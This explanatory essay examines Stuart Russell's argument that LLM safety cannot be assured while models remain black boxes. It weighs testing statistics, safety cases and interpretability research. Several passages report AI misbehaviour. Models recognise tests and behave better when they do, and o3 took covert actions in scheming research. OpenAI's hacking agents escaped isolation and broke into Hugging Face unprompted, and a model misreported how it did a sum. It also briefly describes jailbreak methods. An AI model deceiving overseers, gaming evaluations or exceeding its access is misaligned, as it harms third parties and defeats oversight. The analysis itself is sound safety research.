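# Stuart Russell's black-box argument about the safety of large language models

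## What did Russell say, and what exactly is the argument?

Stuart Russell's black-box argument is, roughly, that nobody knows how large language models (LLMs) work inside, not even the companies that build them, so nobody can assure the models' safety. LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system will not cause specified harms. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's best-known textbook. He has made the argument in many places since 2023, most fully before the US Senate.

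On 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Russell; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern neural networks; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They agreed on a good deal. In the official record, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio calls current methods "not demonstrably safe" and Amodei describes the science of testing AI systems as in its infancy. But Amodei's remedy was better testing, and he expected things to go well once testers could measure the dangers. Russell told the senators that he leaned towards mathematical guarantees. His reason was how companies make LLMs.

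### How companies make an LLM

A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is, which lets it predict the next word. The simplest kind counts how often pairs of words occur, so it rates "happy birthday" as more likely than "happy under". Text generated this way hardly resembles English. A model that uses the previous three words produces passable grammar, but the text drifts off topic. Russell told the subcommittee that the 2023 version of ChatGPT used about the previous 3,000 words (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Counting doesn't work at that length, because almost no sequence of 3,000 words occurs twice. ChatGPT instead uses a neural network, a circuit with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The 2023 version had 175 billion of them.

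To set the parameters, a training program feeds text to the network, compares the predicted next word with the real one, adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats. Russell testified that training involves quintillions of these small adjustments, which he called random. The program chooses text at random but calculates the direction of each adjustment. In a CNN interview two months before the hearing, he compared the network to a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles in which every link is tunable. Engineers tweak the links until the fence is good at predicting words, "and then you hope for the best."

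At this stage the model will imitate anything in its data, including advice on making chemical weapons, so the company trains it in two more rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on many thousands of conversations in which one paid person asks questions and another plays a polite, helpful machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Russell summarized for CNN as "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!", thousands of people rank possible answers. The system derives a measure of quality from the rankings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

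The engineers write the training program, choose the data and define the score, but none of these specifies how the network should get from a question to an answer. Training finds a setting of the parameters that scores well, and any such setting is acceptable. The engineers can print out every parameter and rerun every calculation and still not know whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or assembled it from phrases in its training data. Russell told the senators that researchers built older AI systems, by contrast, from parts they understood, and could usually predict whether a change to the design would help.

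### What the testimony claims

Russell wrote that LLMs are black boxes "not because we cannot examine their internals", but because those internals are largely impossible to understand. In a footnote, he added that researchers have tried to understand them, and pointed to hundreds of papers. The companies still concede a milder version of the point. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading developers admit they do not fully understand their AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, titles a section of *An Alien Mind* (2026) "Intellect we don't fully understand". Both statements are compatible with a lot of partial knowledge. Russell made a stronger claim in 2023, when CNN asked whether anyone knew anything about how LLMs work and he replied that, to a first approximation, the answer was no.

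Russell's main worry about this ignorance is that LLMs may be forming their own objectives and "we have no way to find out ..." When people write, they choose each word to serve larger aims, such as persuading a reader, winning an election or getting someone to marry them. LLM training is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce another's behaviour. Russell thinks it reasonable to expect that a system that learns to imitate these choices will also pick up something like the aims, in the form of "modes" that a turn in the conversation can switch on. His example is Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, urged him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the theme however often he changed the subject.

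The "may" is important because it is only a plausible guess that imitating goal-driven writers produces goals, and the Sydney example is a single conversation. The transcript would read the same if the network had merely continued a familiar kind of love scene without having any goal. Russell can accept this without weakening his argument much, since his complaint is that nobody can tell which of the two happened.

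He also criticised the training that companies add afterwards to improve behaviour. RLHF makes bad answers rarer without eliminating them. He called both RLHF and constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant in which the model criticises its own answers against written principles, "highly porous". His evidence included an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour, along with practical advice on obtaining them. He also cited ChatGPT's invented accusations against real people, including an American law professor and an Australian mayor. These cases show that the training failed, at least on the models of 2023, but not that it failed because nobody understood the mechanism.

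### The argument in steps

Russell did not number his premises. Set out in order, with one gap filled, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody knows the mechanism by which a trained LLM produces its output.
2. So nobody can determine what goals an LLM has acquired, or predict its behaviour in situations unlike those already tried.
3. Developers of a technology that can do grave harm must show that it meets safety criteria before they sell it.
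4. Showing this for an LLM requires the sort of prediction that step 2 rules out. A record of good behaviour in tests is not enough.
5. So LLMs do not qualify for sale where the stakes are high.

Steps 1 and 3 appear almost verbatim in Russell's testimony. He cites nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as precedents for step 3, and says sandwiches face far more regulations than AI does.

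Russell explicitly stated only the part of step 2 about goals. For new situations, he gave the examples of image classifiers that an attacker can fool by invisibly altering a few pixels, and Go programs that an average player can beat with an unusual style of play, even though the programs are rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. He inferred that such systems may fail to generalise beyond their training data. The claim that these failures are unpredictable because the mechanism is unknown is a natural reconstruction of his argument, not something he said.

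Step 4 does not appear in the written testimony, and the conclusion does not follow without it. A regulator who trusted extensive testing could accept the first three steps and still license an LLM. Russell came closest to the step at the hearing when he said that "analytic predictability" is as essential for safe AI as for an aircraft's autopilot. He supplied it a year later at a breakfast in Paris. The transcript is in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), published for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group on AI risk. Testing, he said there, is "just the wrong way of thinking about this altogether", and guarantees can only come from understanding how a system operates. He gave two reasons. First, GPT-4 was tested extensively before release, and users then got round its training with a short string of characters. Researchers he worked with did something similar to another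 model by making 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower, chosen so that the model's next reply would begin with "sure". Second, a system that can plan far ahead might work out that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

On step 5, Russell wrote that providers are responsible for showing that their systems meet the criteria, and that if this is not possible, "so be it." He did not ask Congress to ban LLMs as a class.

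### Three things "cannot be assured" might mean

The claim that the safety of LLMs cannot be assured could mean that nobody has yet shown them to be safe, that nobody could show it with present knowledge, or that nobody ever will for systems of this kind. Russell shifts between these meanings, which lead to quite different policies.

Russell's claim that nobody has shown large language models to be safe is the easy part of his testimony to support. The gaps in the models' safety training are evidence for it. Russell also cites a study by Stanford researchers in which every major LLM failed the European Union's requirements for high-stakes uses.

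The claim about present knowledge also has support. Russell wrote that the field lacks the understanding it would need to prescribe an accepted design with reasonably guaranteed safety properties. Just before that, he named a separate obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to write down a criterion that would rule out exactly those systems that threaten human existence. That obstacle would remain even if a model were perfectly transparent, so complete success in interpretability, the research into what happens inside trained networks, would not by itself be enough to prove a model safe.

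Some phrases in Russell's testimony, such as "impenetrable", lean towards saying that large language models can never be understood. But in the same document he describes interpretability as a new field with better tools than neuroscience has, and at the hearing he expected the right incentives to make companies understand their systems or redesign them. In the CNN interview he said there was "no way to show that large language models and their descendants are safe". The word "descendants" extends the claim well into the future, but he prefaced the claim with "given that we don't know how they work", which makes it conditional on that ignorance lasting.

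Russell's strongest wording comes from a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, in which he said the companies have chosen a technology about which "it's impossible to make high confidence statements" (Russell, 2024). He attached no condition this time. Read literally, this means that such statements will never be possible, but he gave no argument for that. Such an argument would have to explain why we can never understand these systems, not just observe that we don't yet. He came closest in Paris, where he suggested that these networks learn something like a glorified lookup table, a patchwork with no general rule behind it. If that were true of everything an LLM does, there might be no compact explanation to find. But he was using the idea to explain why the networks generalise badly, and he said there was "some evidence" for it.

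### Burden of proof and recall

Russell's policy proposal begins with step 3, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a developer cannot prove that a system is "safe" if nobody can define the word. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Russell (2023) conceded that "safe" is too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He asked instead for proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things: copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real individuals. He acknowledged that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a system could meet them and still do harm.

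Russell wanted a penalty to back up the demand for proofs. He told the subcommittee that systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market". (The transcript on his centre's website, in *AI Regulation*, has "removed" instead of "recalled".) In answer to a question, he said he expected this to work because the company would have to keep its product off the market until it could demonstrate that the violation would never happen again, and it might go out of business in the meantime. It would therefore have a very strong incentive to understand how its system works or, failing that, to build one that it does understand.

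A recall requires only that somebody notice the violation, not a theory of LLMs. Understanding becomes necessary when the company wants to bring the system back, because "never again" is a claim about every future input, and no finite number of tests can establish it. This makes the scheme much harsher than the term "product recall" suggests. Given the testimony's examples of defamation, ChatGPT would have come off the market in 2023, with no clear way to return. Companies might respond with research, but that is a guess about incentives. Some might instead add more filters and hope that a regulator accepted them.

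### Later versions

Since then Russell has varied the standard of proof but not who must meet it. In *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, an interview for the news agency AFP (Fichou, 2025), he asks for guarantees "in the form of either statistical evidence or mathematical proof" that others can inspect. This loosens step 4 considerably. In Paris he had said that guarantees could come only from knowing a system's mechanism, but statistical evidence about its behaviour does not obviously require that knowledge.

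In January 2026, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell again wanted companies to prove that their AI is safe and benefits people, and again granted that "safe" is hard to define. By February he was putting the duty to act on governments. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (2026) reports that he accused them of letting private companies "play Russian roulette" with everyone on earth. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarizes his Guardian column of 17 June 2026 as calling for licensing, with minimum safety standards that developers must meet before they build and release the most advanced systems.

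The headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (October 2026) refers to the difficulty of specifying human wishes, which is different from the permanent claim. According to InternetUA's report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell called it unattainable to build machines that know exactly what people want. That would hold even for a system whose every part was understood. The article appeared just after OpenAI scrapped the model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it to be deceptive. Russell's comment was "I think it's about time". The episode counts a little against what he said in Paris about testing, since testing caught the model, but it doesn't show how many such models tests miss.

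Some of his observations from 2023 are out of date. LLMs could not then add long numbers reliably, despite millions of examples in their training data. They had no memory beyond the text in front of them and could not deliberate at length, because each input passed through a fixed number of circuit layers. This made them poor at complex plans. Russell was still citing the arithmetic failures in Paris in 2024, where he guessed that the whole approach would plateau. Around the time of the Senate hearing, as Pachocki recounts, researchers at OpenAI were getting their first convincing results with models that form a chain of thought before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the number of layers no longer limits how long the model can deliberate. Later models do long sums, operate computers and carry out research projects. None of the five steps depended on the old weaknesses,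 and overcoming them raises the stakes in step 3. In Paris, Russell had said the risk would be greatest with an AI system that had long-term planning ability and direct access to the world.

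## Can a system be shown safe if nobody knows how it works?

Russell compared AI with nuclear power to defend his argument that we can't be assured a system is safe if we don't know how it works. He recalled in the hearing record of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that regulators first asked for reactor designs that would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. The requirement later rose to a million years, and then to 10 million. He credited the progress to "a real scientific understanding of the materials, the designs, redundancy", and said that such an understanding of AI was in its infancy.

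The figure of 10 million years for a reactor comes from a calculation that requires knowledge of the reactor, since nobody has observed one for that long. Whether the comparison helps Russell's argument depends on how much testing can show without such knowledge, and how much the knowledge adds.

### How far testing goes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np is about 3, and it falls as p rises. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

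Engineers would therefore need about 30 million accident-free reactor-years to show by testing that a reactor has at most one accident in 10 million years. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, so this would take about 70,000 years. Reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years so far, with meltdowns at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima.

Software engineers faced the same problem with aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

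Fixing faults as they turn up makes a system more reliable, but progress slows. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a command-and-control program whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

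AI companies have an advantage here because they can easily copy a model and test the copies in parallel. If a company ran 3 billion test conversations and found no serious failure, it could put the failure rate below one in a billion. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that would still allow about one serious failure a day. Someone also has to judge every answer, and spotting a subtle flaw in a long computer program can take much longer than generating the program.

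Modest safety claims, though, don't require knowing how a model works. If a model handles 3,000 typical customer enquiries without a serious mistake, its failure rate on such enquiries is probably below one in 1,000. Russell's view that good behaviour in tests is not enough is false for claims like this. It becomes plausible for harms so grave that even a very low failure rate is too high.

### What knowledge of the parts adds

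Reactor designers arrive at estimates of millions of years between accidents by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and either of two safety systems can stop it. Each system fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands, which gives one accident in 10 million years. Engineers can feasibly run the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support each system's failure rate.

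The calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If 10% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails together about once in 10,000 demands, and the expected interval between accidents drops to about 100,000 years. The tsunami at Fukushima was such a cause, flooding most of the backup generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power.

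Testing is a poor way to find shared causes of failure. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers could run the programs for 100 years, most likely never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

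Engineers can argue that hardware components fail independently based on what they know of the equipment, such as separate power supplies and electrical isolation. That argument is much weaker for programs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program, each written by different people. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

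This matters for LLMs because companies often use one model to screen another's output. If both models learned from much the same text, a request that confuses one may well confuse the other, and an attacker will look for requests that confuse both. It is hard to see how anyone could justify multiplying the models' failure rates to estimate how often both fail without knowing how either works. I think this is the best support for Russell in the engineering literature, because estimating the risk of rare accidents depends on that calculation.

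Littlewood and Strigini make a related point using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that is revised in light of evidence. Someone who starts with no view about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million hours without failure after so short a test, a person must essentially have expected that before the test. Such a belief needs a scientific basis, and for a reactor, much of that basis comes from physics and engineering.

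However, both papers conclude that nobody can demonstrate ultra-high reliability even for complex software that people wrote and can read line by line, so knowing how a system works isn't enough either. Regulators have certified such software anyway. *Design for validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could support one, and rely instead on good practice and documentation. The aircraft autopilot, Russell's model of "analytic predictability", is therefore a less demanding precedent than it sounds.

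British nuclear guidelines took another approach. Designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so the rest of the protection had to come from elsewhere in the plant. An LLM's developer could do something similar wherever a simple barrier stands between the model and the harm, such as a payment limit that the model cannot change.

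### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. This is a serious limitation for LLMs because people constantly give them new tasks and tools, and it gets worse when somebody is trying to make the system fail.

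KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did this by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late.

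Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. Pelrine is a strong amateur, not the average player Russell described in his testimony, but KataGo is still far stronger than Pelrine in ordinary play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the attacks already found, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

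KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was good evidence of how it would do against more of them, but almost no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who searches for weaknesses. Go is also an easy case, because its rules are fixed and nobody disputes what counts as losing. On the other hand, the researchers found the weakness by testing, without a theory of KataGo's internals, and a human could understand the trick well enough to use it. Aggressive testing can find serious failures in a black box, but it can't show that none are left.

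Another problem is that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of AI agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate the problem.

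Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that the models they studied misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they describe training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often noted in their written reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

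Running more tests of the same sort doesn't solve the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A million tests without a failure, all recognised by the model as tests, would show that it rarely fails on such tests, but not how often it fails in real use. Testers can make their tests more realistic, or compare them with records of real use. It would help even more if they could look inside the model to see whether it was treating the situation as a test.

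### Medicines and driverless cars

Russell cites medicines as a precedent for putting the burden of proof on developers. They are an awkward example for him because regulators approve some of them without knowing how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about its mechanism. The evidence for such drugs comes largely from trials in which some patients receive the drug and others don't.

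Drug trials give only limited assurance. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out rates above about one in 1,000. Rarer effects may appear only after approval, and regulators sometimes withdraw a drug because of them. Society accepts this risk because a bad reaction usually harms one patient at a time and doctors can stop the treatment. Later patients also have much the same biology as those in the trial, and a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

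Waymo's driverless cars are a closer comparison, since they rely heavily on neural networks. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo could collect this strong evidence without anyone explaining every parameter in the networks.

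It is weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, the 3/n rule would only put the rate below one death per 90 million miles, which is close to the average on American roads. The same Fortune article reports that the cars handled an unusual situation badly. Several drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept driving on city streets.

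I think the episode supports Waymo's kind of assurance, even though the cars failed, because the mistake was visible and confined to a few vehicles, and the authorities could stop the activity before anyone got hurt. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2024) notes that NASA has demonstrated neural networks in aircraft flight control, an even narrower use, for about three decades. Ladkin distinguishes these networks sharply from LLMs, and expects technical standards to govern AI parts in safety-related systems, as they now govern other digital parts.

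A general-purpose AI agent with access to the internet has fewer of these protections. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested its agents' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. Unlike a drug trial, which can harm the people who enrol in it, this test harmed a company that was not taking part.

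The setting is also less stable, because companies replace their models every few months and evidence about one model may not carry over to the next. Littlewood and Strigini offer a rough formula for relying on a method's track record. After n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the next was unsafe would be 1 in 12. The formula probably understates the risk, since it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

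Recovery is also harder, because a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Waymo can take its cars off the road. Russell recognised this problem in his December 2023 statement and proposed that every copy register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Anyone able to edit the model's software would have an obvious reason to remove that code.

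These differences depend on how people use a model as well as on what it is. An LLM that drafts replies for a clerk to check, with no access to other systems, is closer to a medicine than to OpenAI's hacking agents. Good evidence from trials could support its release even if nobody understood how it worked. Russell's inference that we lack assurance about a model's safety because we don't understand it is therefore too broad as a rule for all LLMs, though it is quite strong for the systems that worry him most.

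### Safety cases

A safety case combines all the available evidence into one argument. The developer states a claim, such as "this model will not give a novice decisive help in making a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims. These might be that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, that filters block dangerous requests, or that staff can stop the model quickly if the filters fail. The developer has to give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why together they are enough to support the main one. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether the same trick would defeat both the model's training and its filter.

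OpenAI has begun to adopt the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company combines these with isolated training environments, alignment tests, monitoring, and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

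Like the reactor's two safety systems, the layers multiply protection only to the extent that they fail independently. A capable agent looking for a way out may find one that gets past several layers at once, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face. The halt system is useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but somebody or something has to notice the problem in time.

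A safety case can also look thorough and be wrong. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and had become largely a paperwork exercise. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The reliability of a safety case therefore depends a good deal on whether outsiders can examine it and reject it, as a nuclear regulator can.

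Safety cases meet Russell's demand that the developer make the argument, but they don't settle how good the argument must be. A case could contain a mathematical proof, or only test results and some optimistic assumptions. Test results that apply to real use could satisfy the looser standard he gave AFP in 2025, but not the one he set out in Paris. Given OpenAI's own admission about rigour, Russell's complaint still stands for now for the most capable models. The company has adopted the nuclear industry's form of argument but doesn't yet have the kind of knowledge that nuclear engineers use to support theirs.

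## How much of a language model can researchers now explain?

Amodei offered a partial reply at the same hearing. According to the record of the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary, he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that several of Anthropic's research projects involve "looking inside" AI systems to learn why they make their decisions. Russell knew about this kind of work, which his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) calls mechanistic interpretability. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers can record every number inside a network, rerun the same input, and change one number to see what happens.

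The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further that year, telling the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem. Responses to the claim appear in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to senators, eventually conceded that it wasn't true. The firm's claim was about open-source models, whose parameters anyone can download, but downloading them only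 gives outsiders access that the companies already had.

Amodei gave a fuller reply in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He agrees with Russell that researchers do not understand how these models work, and calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But he disagrees about how long it will last. He would "bet strongly" that researchers will have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. A scan that found most problems would be very useful, but it would not justify the "never again" promise that Russell wants from a company after a recall.

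Whether researchers can explain a language model depends on how much they have to explain. Accounting for one answer is the easiest task, finding a particular bad goal is harder, and ruling out every bad goal is much harder.

### Features and circuits

A neuron in a network takes numbers from earlier layers and produces an activation, a number that measures how strongly it responds. Researchers first tried to understand networks by looking at what activated each neuron. This sometimes worked well in image networks. Amodei describes a car detector that responded to wheels below the body of a car. But his colleagues found that in language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

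A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. Researchers build and use one like this:

1. They run the LLM on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point in the network. Each recording is a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list, f, with one entry for each possible feature. A common formula is f = ReLU(Wx + b), where training sets W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
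3. A decoder assigns each feature a fixed pattern of activations. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the sum λΣfᵢ penalizes the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.
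5. Researchers, or another LLM, read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and describe what they have in common.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet in this way, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%. Changing a feature's strength can show that it affects the model's behaviour. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. A sensible description of a feature is weaker evidence, because autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, can also score well on common measures.

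Researchers use circuit tracing to follow the features that lead from a prompt to an answer. They replace the model's layers of neurons with features trained to reproduce those layers' output. For one prompt, they hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Each feature's direct effect on later features is then a simple multiplication, so they can calculate which features contributed most to the answer and discard the rest. This leaves a diagram of the main steps, which they test by changing some of the features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

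### Explaining one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

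Russell said in his testimony that he suspected ChatGPT had no coherent internal model of the world to draw on, partly because it had answered that an elephant was bigger than a cat and then that neither was bigger. He conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, since nobody knew how ChatGPT worked. The Dallas experiment is better evidence on a narrow point, that a later model worked out an intermediate fact and used it in at least one case.

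His suggestion that networks resemble a glorified lookup table was also partly right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer. Another group worked like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model reused this table in other sums, so the table was more general than a list of answers. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism it had used.

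Tracing gave the Anthropic researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The method also couldn't show why the model attended to some words and not others, because it held attention fixed.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a case where attention was central. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The team found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. An explanation that lets researchers reverse a behaviour is fairly convincing, but the team chose this behaviour partly because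 it was so simple.

### A return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders soon proved disappointing as practical tools. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which learn a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. The team then made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

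Other researchers questioned whether autoencoders were necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation with about as few active parts as autoencoder features do, and built a circuit tracer that works directly on neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

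Cammarata argues that a neuron starts with one idea and expands to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as a single job.

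Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They used the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still serve unrelated facts at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

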